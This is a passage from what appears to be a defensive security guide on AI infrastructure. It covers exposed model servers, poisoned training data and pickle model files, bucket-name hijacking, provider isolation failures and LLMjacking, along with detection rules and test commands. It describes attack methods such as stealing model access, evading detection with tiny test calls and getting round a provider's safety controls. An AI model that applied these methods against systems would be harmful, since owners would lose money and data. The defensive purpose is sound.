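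*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Of all requests, 76.5% were for model lists, version numbers and similar details. Only 5.8% tried to use a model, and 0.7% tampered with models or administrative functions, in some cases by trying to swap the model for another.

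Request totals from decoy servers measure how much scanning goes on, and some of it is harmless. For example, a researcher counting open Ollama servers requests a list of models, just as an attacker would. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy that received more than 113,000 requests in a month, 23% of which were aimed at AI, and 175 attempts to hijack its model in the final week. The speed of discovery matters to owners because even a server opened only for an afternoon's test can end up on someone's list of open servers.

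An attacker included one decoy in an offering of "free" models. A stranger's coding agent then sent it a real working session, including file contents and a list of the agent's tools, according to OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*. The shop's developers should avoid free endpoints of unknown origin because the operator can read everything they send and choose what comes back.

### Testing from outside

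The assessor begins with every public address and domain name in the inventory, including IPv6 addresses, which people often forget when they write firewall rules. Searching Shodan or Censys for the organisation's name and address ranges may reveal machines missing from the inventory. All testing has to stay within the written scope. It also has to come from outside the organisation's network with the VPN off, because otherwise a server that accepts only office traffic will look open to everyone.

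An open port doesn't prove that a model is available. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), an academic scan of network equipment, counted an endpoint as exposed only if both the application and a model could be identified. The assessor can do the same in stages. This command asks the shop's Ollama server which models it has, with an example address in place of the real one:

```
curl -m 10 http://203.0.113.10:11434/api/tags
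```

If the request times out, something is probably blocking the connection. A 401 or 403 reply means the server or a proxy refused the request. If the server returns a list of models, the assessor sends one short, harmless prompt, and an answer proves that strangers can use the model. The assessor doesn't need to try deleting or uploading anything.

To test a gateway, the assessor requests the model list with no key, with the example key from the setup guide, and with a made-up key. The gateway should refuse all three requests. To test an MCP server, the assessor connects without credentials and asks for the list of tools, but doesn't run any of them.

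An application in front of a managed endpoint needs a different test. The assessor opens the shop's chatbot without logging in and checks whether a visitor can choose a more expensive model or ask for a much longer answer than the website normally gives. They then keep sending questions until the application refuses or the agreed test budget runs out.

### Testing from inside

A closed port today may open tomorrow if the server depends on a single firewall rule, so the assessor also looks at the machine. This command shows which address Ollama is listening on:

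```
ss -tuln | grep 11434
```

A listening address of 127.0.0.1:11434 means only programs on the same machine can connect. HackingPassion treats 0.0.0.0:11434 as open to the world, but a cloud firewall may still be blocking outsiders. The assessor also checks the firewall rules for 0.0.0.0/0 and ::/0, which stand for every IPv4 and IPv6 address. If the software runs in a container, the assessor checks which ports the container publishes, because the program's own setting doesn't show them.

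On a gateway, the assessor confirms that login is enabled, the master key is long and random, and the installed version has no known flaws. Finally, the assessor repeats the requests first sent from outside the company's network, this time from an ordinary machine inside it, such as the intern's notebook. If the model server responds, anyone who takes over that notebook can use the server.

### Closing an endpoint and confirming the fix

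If nobody needs the server, the shop should delete the machine along with its firewall rule. If only programs on the same machine use the model, setting OLLAMA_HOST to 127.0.0.1 is enough. A private network or VPN gives the developer with the laptop access without a public address. A server that has to stay public needs a proxy in front that checks each caller's identity, and the firewall must let only the proxy connect to the model server. Otherwise a stranger can connect directly to port 11434 and bypass the login.

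The proxy should also block the commands that copy, delete and replace models, since an application that only sends prompts doesn't need them. Gateways should likewise let applications reach the address that accepts prompts but restrict the management interface to administrators on a private network.

Rate limits restrict how much each caller can use, but a limit per address isn't enough on its own. Lenhard's decoys received traffic from between 700 and 1,000 different addresses a day. If the chatbot allowed each of 1,000 addresses 20 questions an hour, it could still receive 20,000 questions an hour. With answers of 500 tokens at $15 per million tokens, that would cost $150 an hour. The shop also needs a limit on total use and a maximum length for each answer. But a stranger who uses up the total limit also shuts out real customers, so limits for each logged-in customer are better where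 the application has a login.

Closing the endpoint doesn't undo any compromise that happened while it was open. JFrog, which found the Bifrost flaws, advises owners to treat as compromised any gateway that ran with its management interface exposed and its login off, and to replace all its keys. Wiz gives similar advice for any AI server that has been on the internet without a login. The shop should close the endpoint before replacing the keys, because a stranger who still has access could read the new ones.

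To confirm the fix, the assessor repeats every outside test from the same connection as before, then sends the same request from a machine that should have access. The second request has to succeed, because if both fail, the server may be off and the assessor can't tell whether the firewall works. To test the proxy, the assessor tries a valid key, an invalid key and a direct connection to the model server. Only the valid key should work. To test the rate limits, the assessor sends one question more than the limit allows, first from one account and then spread across several.

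Finally, the developer restarts the machine and redeploys the container, and the assessor runs the outside tests again. A deployment script can undo a change made by hand by restoring the old settings, in which case the shop has to correct the script too.

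## Checking training data, model files and separation between customers

A model's answers depend on files that other people and programs may be able to change, even when its endpoint is closed to strangers. The furniture shop's returns model is trained on order records in one storage bucket, saved as a file in another, and run in a container image that an automated process builds. The assessor has to find out who can read or write to the records, the model file and the image.

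### What each store gives an attacker

| Store | What reading it gives | What writing to it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The customer records in it | Influence over what the next version of the model learns |
| Model files | A copy of the model and any passwords left in it | A model that answers wrongly, or code that runs on the machine that loads it |
| Container images | The program's code and any secrets packaged with it | Code that runs whenever the image starts |
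| Retrieval databases | The documents that the application searches | False answers, or hostile instructions to the model |
| Build pipelines | Source code and the build's credentials | Code in everything the pipeline later produces |

Suppose the shop offers free return shipping only on products the model expects customers to keep. An employee who buys and returns a lot of beds could mark returned beds as kept in the order history. After the next retraining, the shop would start paying for return shipping on beds. The model's code wouldn't change, so a code review wouldn't reveal the fraud. Tampering with a retrieval database works faster, because the application may use the altered document to answer the next question.

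To test access, the assessor puts a dummy file in each store and tries to read it without credentials, then as the intern, then with the role of the program that uses the store. The assessor also tries to add a new file in each of these ways, without overwriting anything. The training job needs to read the order history but not change it, so its attempt to add a file there should fail.

### How IBM's testers reached training systems

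Hawkins describes how IBM's team got into these stores in its simulated attacks. In one, the testers used a phishing message to get into a data scientist's computer and then an Azure notebook. The notebook contained the password for MLflow, a program that tracks training runs and stores the resulting models, and the testers used that password to copy a model. In another, they found a token for the company's source code on a shared drive and used it to change a project file. The training system fetched the file and ran it on a SageMaker machine. Such machines often hold passwords for other systems.

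The testers could also use a leaked key that had AmazonSageMakerFullAccess to attach a start-up script to an existing notebook. When they restarted the notebook, the script ran with administrator rights.

The testers needed only read access to S3 and SageMaker to steal a SageMaker model. To replace one, they needed write access to S3 but still only read access to SageMaker. An assessor who checked only who could change things in SageMaker would therefore miss the replacement attack. Hawkins gives AmazonS3FullAccess as the minimum permission for replacing a model, but that policy covers every bucket in the account. According to AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026), write access to the model's own folder could be enough.

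Hawkins suggests searching CloudTrail for an identity that lists models, reads a model file and writes a new one within 24 hours. A data scientist who updates a model by hand would match this pattern too. CloudTrail doesn't record reads and writes of S3 files unless extra logging is turned on.

### Why loading a model can run code

The IBM testers could take control of a machine by replacing a model file because the models were in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python follows in order. Some instructions import and call a function, so an attacker can write a file that runs an operating-system command of their choice. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* explains that this happens during loading, before the program can check whether the file contains a model. The command can use the permissions of the machine's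 role.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls pickle a code-based format. Data-based formats such as safetensors and GGUF hold only values in a fixed layout, so they contain no instructions. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public library of models, created safetensors for this reason. The PyTorch Foundation now hosts the project (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026).

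Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Few of these files seem to be dangerous. Hugging Face's scanner had results for 8,859 of them and labelled 21 unsafe, but the researchers classified all 21 as harmless. For a company that downloads well-known models, the greater danger may be that someone replaces a file later.

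Scanners look for dangerous instructions in a model file without loading it, but they miss some malicious files and flag some harmless ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. Some scanners can't open every kind of archive that the loading program can, so they can't check the pickle files inside the rest. The researchers' own scanner caught all 92 malicious files in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The result is promising, but the test set included a type of attack that the researchers had discovered while designing the scanner.

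Another defence is a loader that allows only approved functions. One such loader, PickleBall, refused to load 51 of 252 harmless models. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a similar "weights only" mode. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) reported a flaw that let a malicious file get past this mode, so anyone who relies on it also has to keep PyTorch up to date.

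The simplest rule for the shop is to choose a safetensors version whenever one exists. If a model comes only in pickle, a developer can load it on an isolated machine with no cloud role or internet access, save it as safetensors, and use only the converted file.

A model file in a safer format can still be a security risk. Unit 42 found that libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple could run code named in a model's metadata, the descriptive settings that come with it. An attacker can also change the numbers in a safetensors file to make the model give wrong answers.

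### Checking where a file came from

Hugging Face recommends downloading models only from trusted sources and paying attention to commit signing, which links each change to the key of the person who made it. The shop should also record the exact version it tested and deploy that one, because the publisher can replace the latest version at any time.

For its own models, the shop can compute a hash of the model file when training finishes, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Before each deployment, a program computes the hash again and compares the two. The shop has to keep the original hash where people who can write to the model's folder can't change it, or an attacker could replace both the model and its hash.

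SageMaker's Python library checked model files for tampering, but the check had several faults. The library used the same secret key to sign files and to verify the signatures. It stored the key in the container's settings, which SageMaker showed to anyone who could view the model's configuration. A person with that permission and write access to the model's folder could replace a file and sign the replacement. The component that served models through NVIDIA's Triton software loaded pickle files without checking any signature.

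AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) reported a similar fault in SageMaker pipelines in September. Anyone who could view a pipeline's definition could read its key and, if they could also overwrite its files, run code as part of another user's work. In version 3 of the library, AWS uses a private key to sign and a public key to verify, so someone who reads the public key can't use it to forge a signature.

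Version 2.257.2 or 3.11.0 of the library fixes all three faults. Upgrading doesn't remove keys from existing models and pipelines, so the shop also has to rebuild the models and update the pipeline definitions. To test a check, the assessor changes one byte in a copy of a test model and tries to deploy the copy. The deployment should fail if the check works.

### Storage names that an outsider can claim

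An attacker can sometimes replace a model file without any access to the owner's account. By default, no two customers can have S3 buckets with the same name, so the first to use a name owns that bucket. Some tools build the name from a fixed phrase, the customer's account number and the region. An attacker who knows the pattern and the number can create the bucket first and allow others to write to it. If the tool checks only that the bucket exists, it will put the customer's files there, where the attacker can replace them.

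Aqua Security's *Bucket Monopoly* described this problem in six AWS services, including SageMaker. SC Media reported that setting up SageMaker's Canvas tool created such a bucket. AWS fixed the services between March and June 2024, according to The Hacker News (2024).

A similar fault then appeared in the AgentCore starter toolkit, the program that also created overly broad roles. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), published on 16 March, the toolkit didn't verify who owned an S3 bucket it used. An outsider might have inserted code during the build process, which would then have run in AgentCore Runtime. MITRE's *Improper S3 ownership verification in Bedrock AgentCore Starter Toolkit* (2026) lists versions from 0.1.0 up to, but not including, 0.1.13 as affected. Only people who built with one of these versions after 24 September 2025 were at risk. AWS doesn't explain why that date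 matters.

MITRE's record gives the severity as 7.5 out of 10 on an older scale and 5.8 on a newer one. Both scores reflect that the attack is difficult and depends on something the victim does. The record listed no known exploitation when it was published.

Version 0.1.13 fixes the fault, and GitHub's *GHSA-XFHR-Q72Q-JCRJ* (2026) tells developers to also fix any copies of the toolkit and programs derived from it. Upgrading protects later builds, but an agent built earlier could still contain inserted code. The assessor should find out when the shop built each agent and with which version. The shop should confirm that it owns the bucket, then rebuild any agent built with an affected version.

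AWS hasn't published the steps of the attack, but Unit 42 demonstrated a similar one against Google's Python library for Vertex AI. The library built the bucket's name from the region and the project ID, which is often public. The researchers created the bucket in their own project and set up a program to watch it. When the victim uploaded a model, the program detected the file within about 0.8 seconds and had replaced it by 1.4 seconds after the upload. Google's service agent read the replacement at about 2.5 seconds.

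When the victim deployed the model, the pickle file ran the researchers' code on Google's machines. The code obtained a token that let it read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project and list the victim's BigQuery tables.

The attack worked only if the victim hadn't named a bucket and the default one didn't exist yet in that region. Google added a random value to the name in version 1.144.0 and an ownership check in version 1.148.0, released on 15 April 2026. *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Unit 42 saw no real attacks. Google Cloud had already fixed predictable bucket names elsewhere in the same library in version 1.133.0.

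In September 2026, AWS disclosed the same missing check in software that connects to AWS Security Agent, an AI service that reviews code. An outsider could have received a customer's source code, along with any credentials in it. AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) warns that upgrading doesn't free a name that someone else has already registered. This command checks who owns the bucket:

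```
aws s3api head-bucket \
  --bucket security-agent-scans-111122223333-us-east-1 \
  --expected-bucket-owner 111122223333
```

If the command succeeds, the shop owns the bucket. A 404 error means the bucket doesn't exist, so the shop should create it before someone else does. A 403 error means either another account owns the bucket or the assessor lacks permission, and the shop's list of buckets will show which.

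In March 2026, AWS introduced bucket names that only one account can create. They end with the account number, the region and "-an". Customers have to opt in, but AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* includes a service control policy that requires these names for every new bucket. The policy can break tools that create ordinary buckets, so the shop should try it in a test account first. The shop should also be careful about deleting old buckets with ordinary names, since another customer can then claim the name and receive files that a forgotten program still sends there.

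### When customers share a provider's machines

If a provider fails to separate the customers who share its machines, one customer may be able to reach the data of all the others. AI providers are particularly exposed because they run models that customers upload, and these can contain arbitrary code.

Praetorian's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a test that began with a free trial account on a machine-learning platform. The testers deployed a model that accepted a web address in each request, fetched the code at that address and ran it. The model's container could connect to the provider's internal services and databases, which no outside user should have been able to reach. Praetorian doesn't name the platform or say whether the provider fixed the problem.

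Wiz has published better-documented cases. In April 2024, it reported that its researchers had uploaded an altered copy of the language model GPT-2 to Hugging Face, which also runs models for its users. The pickle file gave the researchers a command line on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face scanned uploads and warned about dangerous ones, but still ran them. Working inside the model's container, the researchers got the host machine's credentials from the metadata service and used them to read secrets in the shared cluster, the group of machines that ran the models. An attacker might have been able to use those secrets to reach other customers' models.

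The researchers also examined Spaces, where Hugging Face's users host applications. Running applications were well isolated, but during a build the researchers could overwrite other customers' container images in a shared registry. Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues. It still allows pickle because so many users depend on it.

Replicate, another company that runs customers' models, put requests from many customers in one queue. *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how Wiz researchers uploaded a hostile model that shared a network with one of Replicate's trusted programs. They didn't have the queue's password, but the trusted program had already logged in over an unencrypted connection, so they inserted their own commands into that connection. They could then read a customer's prompt and read or change the answer.

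In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, Replicate admits that it knew it needed to encrypt this traffic but thought its network isolation gave it more time. It removed the models' low-level network access on 2 February 2024 and had encrypted their internal traffic by 20 February. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, the slides from a 2025 Black Hat talk by Wiz, shows the researchers reaching Replicate's queue again, this time by breaking out of the container and finding the password on the host machine.

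The most serious case was SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models. Wiz's *SAPwned* reports that SAP's network restrictions exempted one user ID, which an ordinary customer could use to run a job. On the internal network, the researchers found six file stores that required no login, some with code and training data sorted by customer. They also found an installation service that accepted commands from anyone, and used it to become administrators of the cluster. They could then read the keys that customers had given SAP for their accounts on AWS, Azure and other services. SAP fixed the first flaw on 16 February 2024, but Wiz bypassed the fix 12 days later. SAP had fixed all the reported flaws by 15 May.

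Wiz reported no theft of customer data in its 2024 cases. Researchers examined only four providers, which they chose themselves, so the findings don't show how common such failures are. But the cause was similar each time. Each service ran uploaded code as a normal feature, and the researchers got further because internal systems relied on the network to keep strangers out.

### What to test and what to ask the provider

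| Possible fault | Can the customer test it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Too many people can read or change data and models | Yes | Try to read and write with each identity |
| A model file can run code, or nobody checks its origin | Yes | Identify the format and try to deploy an altered test copy |
| An outsider owns an expected bucket name | Yes | Check the bucket's owner |
| The provider's library has a known flaw | Yes | Compare its version with the security bulletins |
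| One customer can reach another's data | Only with the provider's permission | Ask for test reports and contract terms, and limit uploads |

The shop could open two trial accounts and try to access one from the other, but this test could easily reach systems that belong to the provider or other customers, which AWS's and Google's testing rules don't allow.

The assessor can instead ask the provider for a recent report by independent testers. In a useful report, the testers start from an ordinary customer account, have permission to upload hostile code, and attack both the machines that build applications and those that run them. A test of only the provider's website doesn't show whether customers are separated from one another. The assessor should also ask whether customers' models share machines, whether a model can reach the metadata service, and whether internal services require a login.

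The contract should set a deadline for the provider to tell customers when the separation between them fails. Wiz reported SAP's flaws in January 2024 and published them in July. A clause that covers only confirmed data theft wouldn't have required SAP to tell customers about them, so the clause should also cover serious flaws that researchers find.

No report or contract can guarantee separation, so the shop should also limit what it uploads. The returns model needs data on what each customer bought, when, and whether they sent it back, but not their name or street address. If the provider needs a key to fetch the training data, the shop can create one that allows read access to a single bucket and expires when the training ends. An intruder who stole the key from the provider's systems could then use it to read only that bucket, and only until the key expired.

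## Detecting stolen model access and limiting the bill

A thief with a stolen key to a model can run up the owner's bill and sell access to others until someone revokes the key. This kind of theft, called LLMjacking, usually happens in several stages, and most of them leave traces that the owner can find before the bill grows large.

### The stages and their traces

Suppose a developer at the furniture shop creates an AWS user called catalogue-test, lets it use Bedrock, and accidentally publishes its access key in a public GitHub repository.

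| Stage | What the thief does | Trace in the shop's AWS account |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a key | Finds it in public code, or steals it from a person or machine | Usually none |
| Testing it | Identifies the account, lists the models, sends tiny requests | `GetCallerIdentity`, `ListFoundationModels`, `GetFoundationModelAvailability`; failed or very short model calls |
| Switching on a service | Starts using Bedrock where nobody did before, asks for a higher quota | The account's first model call; `RequestServiceQuotaIncrease` |
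| Heavy use | Sends thousands of requests, often in several regions | A surge of `InvokeModel` or `Converse` events, then token charges |
| Resale | Connects the key to a gateway with paying customers | Unfamiliar addresses and client programs; unrelated prompts in the invocation log |

Thieves find published keys quickly. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment by Entro, a company that sells protection for keys and other machine credentials. Its researchers published working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Strangers first tried the keys after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case.

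Owners are much slower to react. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that 88% of 10,616 leaked keys still worked in August 2026. The median age was five years among the working keys whose creation date the company could read. All the keys had worked when Truffle Security first found them, so the share of all leaked keys that still work is probably lower.

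Thieves' tests of stolen keys have become harder to spot. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes thieves who sent Bedrock a request for an answer of minus one token. Bedrock rejected the request with a ValidationException error, which showed that the key could use the model. A key without permission would have produced an AccessDenied error. Brucato published a detection rule that looks for the ValidationException error.

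That rule would miss a successful test by a newer script. McCloskey (2026), in *Beyond valid credentials*, found the script on VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files. The script first identifies the account and lists the models in each region. It then sends the word "ping" and limits the answer to four tokens, which is a valid request that costs almost nothing. It can also check whether the account has promotional credits to spend.

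Watching for a single API call won't catch every thief. McCloskey's script begins with `GetCallerIdentity`, but none of the thieves in Entro's experiment used it. Cabra suspects that thieves avoid it because defenders watch for it. One thief looked up the account's spending first, and another made nine calls to check which models were available. The shop's chatbot always uses the same model and does neither of these things, so either action by its role deserves investigation.

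In 2024, when customers still had to request access to each Bedrock model, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* found thieves making these requests. Customers no longer have to do this, so a thief's first model call may be the only sign that somebody has started using Bedrock. If the account hasn't submitted Anthropic's form, McCloskey's script stops trying Claude models in that region and moves on to other companies' models.

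### How the market grew

Sysdig, a cloud security company, published Brucato's report in May 2024 and coined the name LLMjacking. The thieves had broken into a system running an unpatched version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and copied its cloud credentials. Their tools could test credentials for ten AI services. Brucato estimated the most they could have spent on Claude 2:

500,000 tokens a minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

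Sysdig's estimate uses the average of the rates for prompts and answers, and assumes full use of the quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in each region. It is therefore the most that the quotas allowed, not a bill that anyone received. Sysdig later raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model. It also found that some buyers of stolen access had been banned by a model provider or lived in countries under sanctions.

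A stolen key can also make its owner appear responsible for what a model produces. Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 became public in early 2025. According to Cabra, the group collected Microsoft customers' exposed keys, got around the safety controls on Azure's OpenAI models, and made deepfakes and explicit images for profit.

Techzine describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, in which three linked actors divided the work of finding exposed AI endpoints, checking that they worked and selling access to them. Decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. The campaign relied more on open servers than on stolen keys, but someone who buys a cheap subscription may not know or care which of the two provides the access.

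### What Google found in 2026

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) added actual charges to these estimates, drawing on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response team, handled that year. The victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transport, in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) quotes the study's main figures: charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victims revoked access.

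Several victims were billed for a service they had never used. David (2026) explains in *LLMjacking* that the intruders used stolen keys to switch on services such as Bedrock or the Gemini API, Google's service for calling its own models.

Intruders most often got in with stolen cloud credentials, including GitHub tokens, service account keys and open login sessions. One group collected API keys from public GitHub repositories and tested them with requests for a single token of output, which the victim's detection tools missed. Another, which Google calls UNC6993, used a fake portal to persuade people to paste in data containing an access token, which gave the group access without a password or a second login factor.

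Google calls the resale gateways LLM Mixers. They pool stolen access from many victims, measure what each subscriber uses and hide where requests come from. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes one called Jet Night, which offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. A supplier of Jet Night's stolen keys made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left one victim with almost $1 million in charges.

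Google believes that Jet Night could profit only by using stolen keys. The price alone doesn't prove this, because a seller could also secretly substitute a cheaper model. The link to a particular victim's keys is stronger evidence.

In another case, an attacker registered a domain name that resembled the name of one of the victim's internal machines and used it to pass the company's AI access to a resale operation called newapi.pro. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports a method that Google calls "burn and rotate". The attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts while watching the victim's billing page to track the cost of the theft.

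Companies tend to call in a team like Mandiant when an incident is serious, so these bills show the cost of a severe theft rather than a typical one. Mandiant also sells its services to companies that fear such attacks. Even so, the study is better evidence of cost than the 2024 estimates because it reports what victims were charged.

### What half a million calls cost

500,000 calls in eight hours is about 17 a second. The busiest day that CyberInsider reports from Sysdig's 2024 data had 85,000 Bedrock requests, or about one a second.

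The cost depends mostly on the length of each request. Suppose a model costs $3 per million tokens in prompts and $15 per million in answers. An assessor should replace these example prices with the provider's current ones.

| Type of request | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Cost of one call | 500,000 calls | A full day at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat question | 2,000 | 500 | $0.0135 | $6,750 | $20,250 |
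| One step by a coding agent | 100,000 | 2,000 | $0.33 | $165,000 | $495,000 |

The coding agent costs much more because it sends the model a lot of code and earlier conversation at every step. At $0.33 a call, a thief can spend $100,000 in a day by making about 3.5 calls a second.

The victim in Google's case paid almost $2 a call, about six times the coding agent's cost per call in the table. The thief's customers may have used a more expensive model or sent even longer prompts. Some of the charges may also have come from outside the eight-hour period.

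### Which logs are on by default

CloudTrail records Bedrock model calls by default, and the account owner can view the last 90 days of them. *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in AWS's catalogue of attack techniques, explains two ways an owner can miss a thief's calls. The history page covers one region at a time, so someone looking at Virginia won't see calls made in Frankfurt. AWS also classes model calls as read-only, so a filter that shows only changes hides them. A separate CloudTrail trail can collect events from several regions and keep them for longer than 90 days.

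AWS's entry lists `InvokeModel`, `InvokeModelWithResponseStream`, `Converse` and `ConverseStream` as the events to look for. The newer bedrock-mantle endpoint uses different permissions, such as `bedrock-mantle:CreateInference`, so a search for those four names may miss calls made there. The assessor should send one request to each endpoint and check what appears in the logs.

Google Cloud always records administrative changes, such as somebody enabling an API. It doesn't record individual model requests unless the customer turns on data access logs.

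The invocation log records the prompts, answers and token counts that CloudTrail leaves out. Without it, the shop could tell that catalogue-test had called a model 40,000 times, but not whether somebody had used the model to write malware.

The invocation log may also discourage some thieves. Brucato found a statement in OAI Reverse Proxy, a program for sharing access to many AI accounts, that it won't use an AWS key if logging is on. The thieves called `GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` to check the setting. That call is a useful warning because ordinary applications don't need to make it.

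The log creates a privacy risk because the shop's copy would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Employees also paste passwords and keys into prompts, and anyone who can read the log can find them there. The rule in detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Prompt or Completion Containing Credentials* searches invocation logs for these secrets.

The shop can reduce this risk by storing the log in a separate account, letting only a few investigators read it and deleting entries after a fixed period. Bedrock has separate settings for recording text, images and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or image). In an account where nobody should be using AI, turning on the log doesn't reduce privacy, since there are no legitimate prompts to record.

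### Detection rules

#### Unusual regions

The shop uses Bedrock only in us-east-1, the Virginia region, so any Bedrock activity elsewhere is suspicious. If a trail sends events from all regions to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, this filter finds them:

```
{ ($.eventSource = "bedrock.amazonaws.com") && ($.awsRegion != "us-east-1") }
```

The first condition selects Bedrock events and the second excludes the approved region. The filter matches requests to list models as well as calls to them, so it can trigger an alert while an attacker is still testing access, before heavy use begins. An employee who opens the Bedrock page in the wrong region may also trigger it.

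#### First use of a model

For this rule, the shop keeps a list of each identity and the models it has called in the last 90 days, and sends an alert when an identity calls a model that isn't listed for it. If the chatbot's role has only used Amazon's Nova Lite, its first call to a Claude model triggers an alert. The developers can prevent a false alarm by adding a new model to the list before they release it.

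The first model call in an account that has never used AI needs a stronger response. Google advises treating any unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical security incident.

A thief who uses the chatbot's credentials to call Nova Lite in Virginia would trigger neither rule. The shop also needs an alert for calls from an address other than that of the chatbot's machine, and one for an unusual number of calls. Amazon GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, automatically looks for unusual model use, which helps companies with too many applications to write rules for each.

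#### New keys

Short-term Bedrock API keys last up to 12 hours, while long-term keys last for days or never expire. Datadog's *Creation of new AWS Bedrock long term access key* describes a rule that sends an alert when somebody creates a long-term key that never expires. CloudTrail records the creation of a long-term key as `CreateServiceSpecificCredential`. If somebody creates the key in the Bedrock console, AWS also creates a user whose name begins with "BedrockAPIKey-".

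Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* suggests identifying a key's type by who made the call, since users have long-term keys and roles have short-term ones. This isn't reliable, because a user made a call with a short-term key in a test described in Sonrai Security's *Cracks in the Bedrock*.

#### Changes to agents

An intruder who changes a trusted agent can keep influencing it after losing the stolen key. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Agent or Action Group Manipulation* describes a rule that checks CloudTrail every five minutes for successful changes to a Bedrock agent's instructions, its tools, the other agents it works with, and the alias that decides which version customers reach. The rule also checks for `PrepareAgent`, the call that puts an edited configuration into effect. It ignores the creation of new agents because developers often create them for harmless reasons.

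Developers also change existing agents regularly, so analysts have to compare each alert with the list of planned releases. If the automated roles that publish these releases cause repeated false alarms, Elastic suggests exempting them from the rule. Exempted roles need separate protection, because an intruder who steals their credentials can change agents without triggering an alert.

The rule would miss changes to the shop's returns agent, which runs on AgentCore, a separate service with its own events. The shop needs a similar rule for `UpdateAgentRuntime`. It also needs one for Lambda events that begin with `UpdateFunctionCode`, to catch changes to the code behind the agent's tools.

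To test the rules, the assessor makes one cheap model call in an unapproved region and edits a test agent. Both actions should produce an alert that reaches someone who knows how to respond.

### Which controls stop the spending

| Control | Does it stop spending? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation-wide denial | Yes, in the accounts, regions or models it covers | The thief can still use whatever the company allows |
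| Quota | No, but it limits the speed | The thief can use several regions or ask for more |
| Short-lived credentials | Only when they expire | A thief who still has a way in can get new ones |
| Budget alert | No | Somebody has to see it and act |
| Automatic cut-off | Yes, after the alarm | It can also cut off real customers |

#### Organisation-wide denials

The strongest protection for an account that doesn't use AI is a service control policy that blocks Bedrock altogether:

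```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "NoBedrockInThisAccount",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "bedrock:*",
        "bedrock-mantle:*"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The policy covers both groups of permissions because blocking one doesn't block the other. Under this policy, catalogue-test's key would be useless for LLMjacking, even if a developer had given that user every Bedrock permission. In accounts that do use AI, the shop can instead block every model and region it hasn't approved.

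These policies don't apply to an organisation's management account, which controls all its other accounts. Truffle Security found 130 working keys for the root users of such accounts, and a root user has full control. The shop should delete any root keys and keep applications out of its management account.

The shop should also test the denial with each type of credential. Sonrai Security found that long-term API keys could get past a service control policy on the bedrock-mantle endpoint, but AWS refused the same request when it used a short-term key or an ordinary signature. AWS says the fault lasted from 4 December 2025 to 26 January 2026 and that it found no affected customers.

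#### Quotas

A quota limits how many requests or tokens a customer can use each minute. Suppose the chatbot never needs more than 15,000 tokens a minute and has a quota of 20,000. A thief who used the full quota all day would consume 28.8 million tokens, which would cost at most $432 at $15 per million. With the 500,000-token quota in Brucato's estimate, the thief could run up a bill of $10,800 a day at the same price.

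Quotas can apply separately in each region, so using four regions would allow four times the usage. The assessor should look for quota increases that are no longer needed and have them reduced where the provider allows it. An alert should trigger when an ordinary application's role requests a higher quota.

#### Short-lived credentials

Short-lived credentials are a good defence against the theft of forgotten keys. Most of the working keys in Truffle Security's sample had never been replaced, and expiry dates would have made them harmless. However, short-lived credentials are a weak defence against a thief who acts quickly. At 17 calls a second, a thief could make about 750,000 calls before a stolen 12-hour key expired.

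Sonrai Security provides a service control policy that blocks long-term Bedrock keys but allows short-term ones. Sonrai also suggests denying `iam:CreateServiceSpecificCredential`, which stops people from creating long-term keys. Two other AWS services, CodeCommit and Keyspaces, use the same kind of credential, so an organization should check whether anyone needs it for those.

#### Budget alerts and automatic cut-offs

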